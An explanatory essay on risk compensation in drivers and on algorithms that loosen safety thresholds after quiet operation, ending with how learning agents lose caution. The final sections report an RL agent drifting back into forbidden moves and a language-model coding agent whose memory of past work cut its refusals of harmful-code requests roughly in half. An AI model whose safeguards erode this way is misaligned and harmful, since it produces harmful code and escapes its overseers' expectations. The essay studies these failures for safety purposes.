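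Norwegian researchers filmed taxis between Oslo and its airport and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front by an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 for those without. At 80 km/h the difference is about 13 metres. Both averages are above the two seconds the Highway Code recommends, so the drivers with anti-lock brakes had given up part of their safety margin but still had some left.

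### Car safety rules

Peltzman tested his model in *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975). American regulators had made several safety devices compulsory in the 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, tougher windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that yearly deaths would be 20% higher without them. Peltzman used data from before the rules to estimate how deaths varied with income, alcohol, speed, the share of young drivers and other factors, then projected deaths for the years after. Actual deaths were no lower than the projection. He called the offset to the devices' expected benefit "virtually complete" and found signs that some car occupants had been saved while more pedestrians had died. He was more guarded about driver behaviour, describing the evidence in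 a companion study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

Peltzman's result depends heavily on a projection of the deaths that would have occurred without the rules, which nobody can observe. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted it with earlier research in which belts and federal standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the series to 1981 and added car weights, lorry traffic and types of road. They found some offsetting, but the engineering effect was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, used richer data and found little or no offsetting. Garbacz later reported signs of offsetting after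 seat-belt laws in New Zealand and the United States, which suggests that these estimates depend considerably on the data and the model.

Britain's seat-belt law of January 1983 is a better case for separating a measure's effects on the people it protects from its effects on everyone else. Harvey and Durbin modelled monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984. They estimated that after the law, casualties fell 23% among car drivers, while deaths rose 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They were cautious about what caused the increases. If belted drivers did cause them, the law still brought a large gain, but it also put people outside the car at greater risk.

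The evidence closest to showing a full return to the earlier level of risk comes from Formula One, which rewards speed. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, as drivers became more reckless in safer cars.

### Drivers with cruise control

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a driver-chosen time gap behind the vehicle ahead. In a simulator study by Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis, one of several in Vrolix's review, people using it drove faster, let the gap shrink further and braked harder, whatever their usual driving style. Ward and colleagues tested a prototype on a real motorway and also found higher speeds and shorter gaps, along with poorer lane-keeping and more failures to give way.

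Other experiments measured attention. Rudin-Brown and Parker had 18 people drive round a test track and press the brake pedal when the brake lights of the car ahead came on. With cruise control they responded within a safe time about a third less often, and thrill-seekers did worst. In Nilsson's simulator, drivers came upon a stationary queue, which the cruise control could not handle. Drivers using it braked too late and hit the queue more often than unassisted drivers, even though the researchers had told them about the limitation.

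Choosing a higher speed is ordinary risk compensation. Braking late for a queue is closer to misplaced reliance, since the driver has left a task to the system and stopped checking it, perhaps without feeling any bolder. Stanton and colleagues found no change in speed or following distance among 12 drivers, yet four of them hit the car in front when the system failed. An inspector who logged only speed and distance would have concluded that the drivers' safety margins were intact.

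These experiments date from 1995 to 2004, and most used simulators, a test track or a prototype. They are reasonable evidence of the ways people adapt to a driving aid, but much weaker evidence of how much drivers adapt to current systems, especially those that also steer.

### Falling deaths and an unmeasured target

American road deaths per mile fell by 37% between 1994 and 2013, which seems hard to square with constant risk. Wilde's reply was that deaths per mile are the wrong measure. His theory concerns accidents per hour on the road or per head of population, and

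deaths per head = deaths per mile × miles per head

so each mile can become safer while people use the improvement to travel further. To cancel the American fall, each person would have had to travel 59% more miles. Wilde maintained that deaths per head had shown no downward trend during the twentieth century, once he allowed for periods of high unemployment. Later figures are against him. *Behavioural and Analytical Considerations in Transport Safety policy* reports dramatic falls over forty years in Sweden and the United Kingdom, per head as well as per kilometre, and American road deaths per head more than halved between the mid-1960s and 2012.

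A defender can answer that the target must have dropped, but critics call the theory circular because it can explain any accident level by assuming whatever target fits. No accident statistics could refute it unless somebody measured the target separately, and the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik complained that Wilde had not explained how to do that.

In *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, Wilde argued that the economy influences people's target level of risk, because they accept more risk when driving brings them more money and pleasure. He showed that road deaths per head in seven countries varied with the state of the economy. The theory does make a real prediction here, but a boom also changes how many lorries are on the road and who can afford to drive. The Vienna Risk-Taking Test, described in *Behind the Wheel of a Truck Simulator*, measures accepted risk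 more directly, without counting accidents. People view 24 traffic situations and press a key at the point where they would no longer carry out a manoeuvre. However, their choices at a screen can't establish what controls a nation's death rate.

Some safety measures give drivers nothing to react to. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which invite people to drive faster, with shatterproof windscreens, which do not. The American safety researcher James Hedlund proposed four conditions for compensation, which Vrolix sets out: people must notice the measure, it must affect them, they must have a motive to change their behaviour, and they must be free to do so. Padded instrument panels hardly meet the first condition. Several of the devices in Peltzman's study were of that kind, which is another reason to doubt his finding that compensation completely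 offset the safety gains. Wilde answered that any gain from such measures is temporary, because people eventually perceive the lower accident rate and respond to it. That would require them to detect a modest fall in an already low accident rate and then take just enough extra risk to reverse it.

In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes tried to reconcile the conflicting results by suggesting that risk returns fully to its earlier level only where people can act in ways that cancel the change. In a driving simulator that allowed such actions, drivers overcompensated on some measures. Adding this condition makes the theory easier to test, but it means dropping the claim that every safety measure fails unless it changes people's target level of risk.

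The partial version of the theory has practical uses. In New South Wales, drivers went 3.2 km/h faster for each extra 30 cm of lane width, and Ontario drivers slowed by about 1.7 km/h for each 30 cm removed. *Risk compensation deniers* (Adams, 2007), which defends the idea, notes that research behind Britain's official street-design guidance mentions risk homeostasis by name. A planner who narrows a lane only needs drivers to respond to what they perceive. They don't have to return to a fixed accident rate. On present evidence, drivers often respond. Their response usually offsets between none and most of a safety gain, and rarely all of it.

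### A machine with a target risk

Wilde's loop describes a machine built to hold a target risk better than it describes people. Suppose the warehouse robot may choose its own speed and routes as long as its estimated collision rate stays at one per million hours. A new sensor halves the chance of a collision in each encounter with a person. The robot can now meet its target with twice as many encounters, so it saves time by taking busier aisles and has as many collisions as before. To halve the harm, somebody has to lower the target to one per two million hours.

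Something similar happens if the distance is fixed and the robot can choose its speed. At the earlier distance of 1.90 m, improving its brakes from 2.0 to 3.2 m/s² would let it travel at about 1.37 m/s rather than 1.0 m/s. If the manager caps the speed at 1.0 m/s instead, the better brakes leave 0.39 m to spare. The cap works like Hedlund's fourth condition, by removing the robot's freedom to use the improvement to go faster.

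Some of the objections to Wilde don't apply to such a robot. Its target is a number that an inspector can read, and an improvement too small for a human to notice still changes its behaviour once it enters the risk estimate. Algorithms that steer towards a set error rate already work this way. The biased reading is still a problem, because a robot whose risk estimate is ten times too low will settle at ten times its target. Even then, it will have only one collision in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous work, so there will be little evidence of the mistake.

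A target per hour also places no limit on the number of hours. At one collision in a million hours, one robot working day and night would have a collision about every 114 years, but a thousand of them would have about nine a year. Counting collisions per delivery can hide this, since a robot that speeds up while keeping the same hourly collision rate makes more deliveries for each collision, much as faster cars cover more miles for each death. The target has to specify whose injuries count. If it covers only warehouse staff, the robot can meet it by moving its riskier driving to the loading bay, among the visiting lorry drivers.

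## Algorithms that relax a threshold after quiet operation

Engineers have built systems that aim for a set level of risk, though mostly in simulation. Some use an algorithm that loosens a threshold slightly after every step without a failure and tightens it after a failure, which keeps the average failure rate near a chosen figure. Others loosen a threshold only as far as a measurement shows is safe, aiming for no failures at all. The mathematics behind both is sound, but it relies on assumptions about the world that may be false.

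### Bolder after every quiet step

The first kind of algorithm comes from forecasting. A forecaster might predict a range for tomorrow's temperature, such as 12 to 18°C, and want such ranges to contain the true value 95% of the time. Conformal prediction methods use past errors to set the width of the range. The basic versions assume that new data resemble the old. Gibbs and Candès removed that assumption in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method widens the range after a miss and narrows it a little after a hit. They proved that the share of misses approaches the target, 5% in this example, for any sequence of data.

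Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, applied the idea to actions. Their conformal controller has a single adjustable number, λ, which sets how boldly a machine acts. After each step the machine records a loss between 0, when nothing went wrong, and 1, the worst outcome. It then updates λ:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η × (ε − loss)

Here ε is the target for the average loss, and η, the learning rate, sets how far one step can move λ.

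If ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, and every step is either quiet, with loss 0, or a failure, with loss 1, then a quiet step adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to λ and a failure subtracts 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. Nineteen quiet steps therefore cancel one failure, which matches the target of one failure in 20 steps. A larger η makes every change bigger, but 19 quiet steps still cancel one failure.

Suppose λ is the number of metres subtracted from the warehouse robot's 2.0 m safety distance, each step is a shift, and a failure is an injury. After 100 quiet shifts, the robot keeps a distance of 1.5 m. An injury on the next shift restores only 9.5 cm, which 19 more quiet shifts remove again. Under this rule, the distance keeps shrinking past 1.5 m until people are injured on about one shift in 20.

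In this respect the controller works like Wilde's thermostat, though Lekeufack and colleagues don't make that comparison. The target ε is the setting, the recorded loss is the reading, and λ is the adjustment. The rule uses ε as a target risk, not as the limit an engineer may take it for, so the robot takes more risk when there are too few failures.

### The long-run bound

The proof that the average loss stays near the target is short. Adding up the updates over t steps gives

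λ(t+1) = λ(1) + η × (ε × t − total loss)

and rearranging gives

average loss = ε + (λ(1) − λ(t+1)) / (η × t)

This holds for any sequence of events, even one an adversary chose. The average can be well above ε only if λ has fallen a long way. If λ has a lower bound, the excess shrinks towards zero as t grows.

Lekeufack and colleagues get that limit by assuming that the machine is "eventually safe". There must be a cautious setting, λ_safe, such that the average loss is no more than ε whenever λ stays at or below that setting for K steps in a row. Take K = 1. Once λ is at or below λ_safe, the next loss is at most ε, so the next update cannot lower λ any further. Since one update lowers λ by at most η, it can never go below λ_safe − η, provided that it starts above that level. Therefore

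average loss ≤ ε + ((λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + 1) / t

For other values of K, K replaces the 1. In the example, a machine that starts at λ_safe has at most 51 failures in its first 1,000 steps. One that starts 0.5 above λ_safe may have five more.

The assumption that a safe option exists always holds for a forecaster, because an infinitely wide range never misses, but it can be false for a machine. In Lekeufack and colleagues' simulations, people sometimes walked into a robot that had stopped, so even stopping is not always safe. A car in the fast lane of a motorway may have no safe action at all.

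Researchers have also applied these methods to language-model agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses the same update rule to set how cautious an agent is. Its proof relies on a harmless default action, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. *CORA* (2026) uses a related method to keep the rate of harmful actions by agents that operate phones within a limit the user sets.

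### A simulated robot among real pedestrians

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the controller on overhead video of pedestrians at Stanford University. They added a simulated robot that used predictions of where people would walk next to cross the scene. The sign of λ is reversed in this test, where λ multiplies a penalty for paths close to people, so a larger λ makes the robot more cautious. The target was an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person.

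| Planner | Time to goal | Closest approach | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | Yes |
| Controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | Yes |
| Controller, η = 100 | 17.4 s | 1.14 m | 3.8 m | No |
| Controller, η = 500 | 17.3 s | 1.12 m | 4.0 m | No |
| Controller, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.6 m | No |
| Adaptive prediction ranges | 24.7–27.2 s | 0.08–0.80 m | 4.6–5.2 m | Yes |
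| Always cautious | Never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | No |

With a learning rate of 100 or more, the conformal controller reached the goal without a collision. At 50, the penalty grew too slowly when people came near, and the robot hit someone. The planner that used adaptive prediction ranges widened them after any wrong prediction, even about a pedestrian far away, and often left the robot with nowhere to go. The conformal controller was faster because it responded only to how close the robot actually came to people.

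Every planner in the table beat the 2 m target for average distance, including the one that ignored people and collided, so guaranteeing that target doesn't rule out collisions. The successful runs were safe because λ changed quickly enough, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The results also come from one recorded scene, so the people in it couldn't step aside for the robot or be startled by it.

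Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, found a similar gap between average loss and collisions. Their controller loosens or tightens a collision-avoidance rule according to recent prediction errors. In another scene from the same dataset, they tried five targets for the average loss, and the result was close to the target every time. From the strictest target to the loosest, the robot was in collision for 0, 0, 4, 0 and 18 frames of video, compared with 14 frames without adjustment. Adjustment helped at four of the five targets, but meeting the target did not reliably predict how long the robot was in collision. Huriot and Sibai say that their method does not guarantee collision avoidance.

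The controller is better suited to running a conveyor belt. In another simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, it sets the speed of a belt from which a robot picks items, with a target of at most 5% failed grasps. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps, the average failure rate stayed within the target. The robot also picked about as many items as it would have at a speed chosen by someone who knew the true failure rates. A failed grasp does little harm and is detected immediately, and failures are frequent enough for the controller to find the right speed quickly.

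### A safety filter that moves its own threshold

A safety filter checks each action that a machine's main program proposes and hands control to a backup program if the action looks unsafe. Some filters judge this by a safety value, a learned score that is low when the machine may be heading for a failure it cannot avoid. These filters usually switch at a fixed threshold, which works badly when the score is wrong, as it often is in situations that were rare in training. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) therefore introduces ACoFi, a method in which the threshold changes.

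At each step the filter predicts the safety value that will follow from the proposed action. After the action, it calculates an updated value from the new camera image. If the prediction was too high by more than the current allowance, the filter records an error. Predictions that were too low don't count as errors. The filter adds the allowance to its threshold. The allowance is set to cover a share of the past overestimates, and Gibbs and Candès's rule determines that share.

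In the first experiment, the target error rate was 20% and the learning rate was 0.05. Each accurate prediction raised the filter's current tolerated error rate by 0.01, and each error lowered it by 0.04, so four accurate predictions cancelled one error. After a long enough run of accurate predictions, the allowance drops to zero and the main program gets more freedom. After enough errors, the allowance becomes infinite and the backup program takes over regardless of the score.

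Accurate safety predictions are a better reason to loosen the threshold than an absence of accidents. If the filter badly overestimates the safety of an action and nobody gets hurt, an accident log has no entry for that step, but ACoFi records an error and tightens the threshold.

Huriot and colleagues compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold in two simulations. In the first, a car had to reach a goal past two obstacles, either with the steering and speed it had in training or with random disturbances to one or both. In the second, called CarGoal, a car had to find a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The figures are average steps per run, out of about 600 in the first simulation and 1,000 in CarGoal.

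| Test | Unsafe steps, fixed | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Backup steps, fixed | Backup steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car as trained | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Random speed and steering | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |
| CarGoal, 20% target | 140.1 | 36.0 | 435.0 | 424.4 |
| CarGoal, 10% target | 140.1 | 19.9 | 435.0 | 463.4 |

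ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps in every test. But a step was counted as unsafe when the learned safety value fell below a limit, not when the car hit something. Both filters rely on that same value, so the count may miss hazards where the value is wrong.

In the first simulation, ACoFi also used the backup program more often than the fixed filter in every condition, and more than twice as often when the car was as it had been in training. Part of its advantage there may be extra caution, which a higher fixed threshold might also have provided. Extra caution is a weaker explanation for the CarGoal results. With error targets of 20%, 30% and 40%, ACoFi used the backup program slightly less than the fixed filter and still had more than two-thirds fewer unsafe steps.

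In CarGoal, both filters greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached, from 5.9 per run without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed filter and between 0.8 and 1.3 with ACoFi, depending on the target.

ACoFi's proof guarantees far less safety than these results show. With a 20% target, it would allow the main program about 120 unsafe steps in a run of 600, whereas the worst measured average was 2.4. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and don't claim that the backup program is safe.

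### Where an average isn't enough

Injuries are harder to control this way than dropped items. Suppose the warehouse manager sets ε at one injury in a million shifts. Even if the robot starts at its safe setting, the bound on the average injury rate after t shifts is 10⁻⁶ + 1/t. After 1,000 shifts, the bound is still about 0.1% per shift, a thousand times the target. The second term takes a million shifts to shrink to the size of the first, so the manager waits about as long as under the rule of three.

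The controller also becomes useless for adjusting the distance. With η = 0.1 m, each quiet shift would bring the robot closer by a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. To get from 2.0 m to 1.5 m in 1,000 quiet shifts, the manager would have to set η to 500 m, and a single injury would then push the robot back by about 500 m.

A rule that learns from failures is poorly suited to preventing irreversible harm. It tightens the threshold only after someone has been hurt, and it needs further failures before it can settle on a value. The manager could instead record a failure whenever the robot comes within 0.5 m of a person. These near misses happen often enough for the rule to work, but the guarantee would then apply only to near misses and not to injuries.

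A minimum distance, such as 1.8 m, would also help, because the robot could then come no closer however long it had operated quietly. This floor can only make the robot more cautious than the update rule would, so it doesn't weaken Lekeufack and colleagues' bound.

Unrecorded failures are a more serious problem. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), which presents a later version of the forecasting method, explains that the guarantee depends only on the recorded sequence of hits and misses. If staff report only half of all failures, the true failure rate will settle at twice the controller's target, as with Wilde's drivers who perceive half of the risk, although the controller's records will show that it met the target. Late reports also cause trouble. In the earlier example, if an injury is reported 100 shifts late,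 the robot can come half a metre closer in the meantime.

An average can also hide when failures occur. A warehouse that runs a tenth of its shifts at night could meet a 5% target with no failures by day and failures on half the night shifts. Gibbs and Candès's first paper included a result about shorter periods, but *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) points out that it required three assumptions, including that the size of the change in conditions is known. None of the three can reasonably be expected to hold in practice, and the later paper gives a bound that doesn't need them.

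Holding the average error rate close to its target has a drawback even when errors are frequent and harmless, because the method has to compensate for luck. Take a forecasting method that should miss 5% of the time. Over 10,000 steps it should miss about 500 times, but chance alone would typically move a perfectly calibrated method's count by about 22 either way. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) gives a bound for the adaptive method with a fixed learning rate. For scores between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the count is never more than 11 away from its expected value. To stay that close, the method narrows its ranges after a lucky run and widens them after an unlucky one, even if nothing about the world has changed.

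Gui and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this. Over T steps, chance moves the error count by an amount proportional to √T. A method that must keep the count within a band that grows more slowly than √T has to keep departing from the correct setting. A band that grows at least as fast as √T increases these departures by at most a constant factor. Gui and colleagues propose using an ordinary calibrated threshold and overriding it only when the count is about to leave the band. Another remedy is to shrink the learning rate over time so that the threshold settles, but a robot with a very small learning rate would also be slow to tighten its threshold when its brakes began to wear.

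### Widening a safe region by measurement

Another family of algorithms tries to avoid failure at every step, including while it is learning. It starts from settings already known to be safe and adds new ones only when a measurement shows that they must be safe too. The best-known example is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe a simpler relative called LoSBO. It accepts an untested setting if

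y − E − L × d ≥ h

where y is the safety measured at a setting already tested, and E is the largest possible measurement error. L is the fastest rate at which safety can change from one setting to another, d is the distance between the two settings, and h is the least safety that anyone will accept.

If a tested setting has measured safety y and the measurement error is at most E, its true safety is at least y − E. Moving a distance d from that setting can reduce safety by at most L × d. The algorithm therefore tries a new setting only if y − E − L × d is at least h, the minimum safe level. Every setting it tries has passed this check or belongs to the safe starting set, so it never tries an unsafe one if E and L are correct.

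Suppose that the warehouse robot keeps 2.0 m from people and the engineers want to know how fast it can safely go. They move a dummy towards it at 1.6 m/s and measure the gap left when the robot stops. They require a gap of at least 0.33 m, allow 0.05 m for measurement error, and assume that each extra 0.1 m/s costs at most 0.2 m of gap, so L is 2. A speed of 0.5 m/s is known to be safe. With the braking and reaction times from the earlier example, the tests would go like this:

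| Speed tested | Gap measured | Extra speed allowed | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.37 m/s | 0.87 m/s |
| 0.87 m/s | 0.62 m | 0.12 m/s | 0.99 m/s |
| 0.99 m/s | 0.44 m | 0.03 m/s | 1.02 m/s |
| 1.02 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.01 m/s | 1.03 m/s |
| 1.03 m/s | 0.38 m | None | 1.03 m/s |

The increases get smaller as the gap approaches its minimum. The robot's speed limit stops rising at 1.03 m/s, a little below the true limit of 1.07 m/s, because the algorithm allows for measurement error. Unlike with the conformal controller, repeating the same test has almost no effect. A thousand more tests at 0.5 m/s would barely raise the first limit, whereas a thousand quiet steps would raise the conformal controller's λ by 5.

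SafeOpt itself uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the gap at untested speeds and puts a band of uncertainty around each prediction. The lower edge of the band replaces y − E. The algorithm tests the setting with the most uncertain prediction among those that might be best or might enlarge the safe region. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to handle several safety limits at once when tuning robots.

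*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt enlarges the safe region in every direction, even where the results are known to be worse. In a workplace, that would mean loosening some margins for no reason. The paper's method expands the region only towards settings that might be best. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) drops the separate limit L and relies on the Gaussian process alone. For moving systems, *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) adds a requirement that the machine can always return from wherever it explores.

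### A drone that revised its own limits

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes tests of a related method on real drones. The drone had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m while a program learned to fly it. Its safe region was the set of heights and speeds from which a safety controller could still avoid both surfaces, even under the worst unexpected forces within an assumed range. The learning program could do anything inside this region, but the safety controller took over at the edge.

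The system first assumed a deliberately wide range of forces, which made the drone's safe region small. After ten seconds of flight, it estimated a new range from its own measurements and enlarged the region. The new region was too large because the estimate used only a few data points. However, the system also compared each new measurement with the range it had assumed. The forces soon came close to the edge of that range, the system's confidence in its model dropped, and the safety controller kept the drone away from the ground. A third estimate, from 20 seconds of data, gave a region between the first two in size, and the drone then flew without further interventions of this kind.

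In another test, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan near the floor during a flight. Without the check on its assumptions, the drone hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, it detected that the airflow didn't match those assumptions and stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight. The system didn't recalculate its safe region in this test, so the improvement came from the check alone. Fisac and colleagues describe two versions of the check. The one used here needs less computation, and its guarantee covers only the drone's immediate surroundings.

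This arrangement tightens faster than it loosens. Enlarging the region took a batch of flight data and about two seconds of calculation, but the safety controller could take over as soon as confidence fell. The conformal controller also adjusts more after a failure than after a quiet step, but it tightens only after the failure has happened. The drone tightened when its measurements began to disagree with its model, before it had hit anything. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) continues work on this kind of safe region.

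### When the model is wrong

The warehouse robot's certificate depends on an accurate value of L. Suppose the engineers had assumed that each extra 0.1 m/s reduces the gap by at most 0.1 m, half the original figure. After the first test, they would have let the robot go straight from 0.5 m/s to 1.24 m/s. At that speed the real gap is about 6 cm, not 33 cm. Conditions can also change after the tests. If the brakes weaken from 2.0 to 1.2 m/s², a robot travelling at the certified 1.03 m/s needs about 2.34 m to avoid the dummy and has only 2.0 m.

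Fiedler and colleagues measured how often such errors lead SafeOpt to try unsafe settings, using an artificial test problem and 10,000 runs for each version. With the correct formula for the uncertainty band, SafeOpt never tried an unsafe setting. With a common shortcut, a band of two standard deviations either side of the prediction, it did so in 2,862 runs. With the correct formula but a smoothness figure a quarter of the true one, it did so in 1,338 runs, although the calculation was supposed to limit this to 1% of runs.

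The percentages come from a single artificial problem, so they don't carry over to real machines. However, Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that did without a shortcut. The correct formula needs an abstract measure of how smooth the unknown function is, and they found no practical way to calculate this measure for a real machine. LoSBO instead uses only L and E, which engineers can relate to things they know, such as how sharply a robot's stopping distance grows with speed.

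Engineers can't safely measure L, how steeply safety falls, in the same tests, because they would have to try settings that they don't yet know to be safe. They have to estimate it from physics, the design or experience with similar machines. If they choose a very high L to be careful, the algorithm may never leave its starting region.

It is hard to see what L could be for a language-model agent. The method needs a measure of distance under which nearby requests cause similar amounts of harm. The instructions "delete the temporary files" and "delete the files" differ by one word, but the second could destroy a company's records. An agent could carry out the first many times without trouble, and this would put no bound on the harm from the second.

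## How learning agents lose caution without anyone deciding it

The algorithms described so far loosen a threshold because their designers gave them a rule for it. An agent can also lose caution as a side effect of learning something else. In reinforcement learning, an agent that avoids accidents stops collecting examples of them, and its estimate of the danger can decay. In a language-model agent, notes from ordinary work can change how the model handles a request it would once have declined. Neither process alters a threshold, so an inspector checking for altered thresholds would miss both.

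### Forgetting dangers that no longer happen

A common kind of reinforcement-learning agent, the deep Q-network, uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. The agent keeps its recent experience in a replay buffer and trains the network on samples from it. Early in training, the buffer contains many accidents, and the network learns to give low scores to the actions that led to them. Suppose the buffer holds the last 100,000 steps. An agent that has an accident every 1,000 steps will have about 100 accidents to learn from. Once it has improved to one accident every 200,000 steps, the buffer will contain no accidents about 61% of the time.

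The network computes all its estimates from the same set of adjustable numbers, or weights, so training on common situations also changes its estimates for rare or missing ones. Eventually it may rate a dangerous action highly again, leading the agent to try it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting because the loss of earlier learning can be so thorough.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the problem in a simple game. A player on a hill earns more reward higher up but falls off the edge by climbing too far. The agent quickly learned to turn back in time, but with further training it began to climb whatever its position, and it fell. A larger penalty for falling doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty has no effect once the falls have left the buffer of past experiences the agent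 trains on. Keeping every experience doesn't solve it either, because accidents become an ever smaller share of the samples.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability of a disaster within the next few steps. After each disaster, the agent files the steps that led to it in a permanent store of dangerous situations. Half of the fear model's training examples come from that store, however rare disasters have become. The main network then learns from a reduced target:

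target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation s′, F(s′) is the fear model's probability of disaster from there, and λ is the weight given to fear. In the hill game λ was 40 and the agent could earn at most 1 point per turn, so a 10% chance of falling carried a 4-point penalty.

All the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In a second game, balancing a pole on a cart, the method worked reliably only when the warnings covered the 20 steps before a fall, because with five steps left it was too late to recover. In the Atari game *Asteroids*, the fear model raised scores and reduced lost lives, but in *Seaquest* the agent scored more while losing lives about as often as before.

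The method assumes that a well-performing agent rarely comes near danger. If the best possible agent spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone, fear reduces the average reward by at most λ × ε. With λ at 40 and ε at 0.1%, that is 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The warehouse robot has to work among people and might spend 5% of its time in such a zone. The bound would then be 2, which exceeds the maximum reward of 1 and so guarantees nothing. The fear model also has to be trained on examples of disasters, which would have to come from a simulator or other robots.

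### What later tests of forgetting found

*Trial without Error* (2017) tested whether forgetting was the cause. An agent learned to play the video game *Pong* while a program blocked every attempt to enter a forbidden zone. The experimenters then switched off the randomness in the agent's choices, its learning, or both, and counted its attempts to enter the zone per 100 episodes.

| Agent's choices | Still learning | Learning switched off |
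|---|---|---|
| Partly random | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Never random | 7.9 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, but switching off the learning helped in both cases. Long after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%.

This agent had a perfect accident record because the program blocked every attempt to enter the zone. A second agent had the same protection early in training and then only a penalty for entering, and it kept entering at a low rate. Anyone who removed the block because of the first agent's record could expect the same result. Careful agents also make dangerous moves so rarely that examples are slow to collect. The human overseer needed four hours to label 120 dangerous moves by a beginner, but collecting as many from an agent that already avoided them would have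 taken about 110 days.

Replaying old accidents has had mixed results as a remedy. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. Starting some practice runs from situations that had previously ended badly made the agent navigate more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve. Lipton and colleagues had also tried showing the main network its disasters more often, without success.

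Forgetting is still a problem for methods designed to learn safely. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained a simulated robot arm to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, and then to do all three again. Throughout, the arm had to avoid tipping a coffee mug that stood in the way. With constrained policy optimization, a standard safe-learning method, violations rose sharply when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when the button task was repeated. The first rise could be due to inexperience with a new movement, but the second is better evidence of forgetting because the arm had already trained on that task.

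Coursey and colleagues also tried a method that penalises violations and protects the weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. It avoided the sudden rises but completed only 14% of tasks, compared with 85% for constrained policy optimization. Protecting weights was probably not the main reason for the low figure, since two other safe-learning methods that don't protect weights completed only 12% and 1%. In two simpler tests, where robots that repeatedly lost and regained limbs had to run below a speed limit, the weight-protecting method had the fewest violations and earned about as much reward as the other safe methods.

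A variant that gave less protection to weights associated with past violations, so that the network could overwrite them, barely reduced violations. An agent seems to need to retain the rule itself, and forgetting some unsafe behavior is not enough. Stopping all learning would preserve the rule, but it would also keep the agent from adapting to changes such as worn brakes.

### Agents that change through their own work

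Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for cases in which a language-model agent's self-improvement leads to unintended harm. They looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps the agent follows).

In the main memory experiment, a coding agent built on a large Chinese model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of software problems and summarised the strategies it had used. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code, first without those summaries and then with them in its prompt. Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests for which the agent produced code that counted as harmful under the test (the attack success rate) rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the summaries, the agent neither refused nor produced such code.

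The strategies came from ordinary programming work, so nobody had taught the agent to accept harmful requests. But the experiment only compared having notes with having none, so the agent may have learned a habit of carrying out tasks, or any long technical text might have had the same effect. Notes of equal length on an unrelated subject would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

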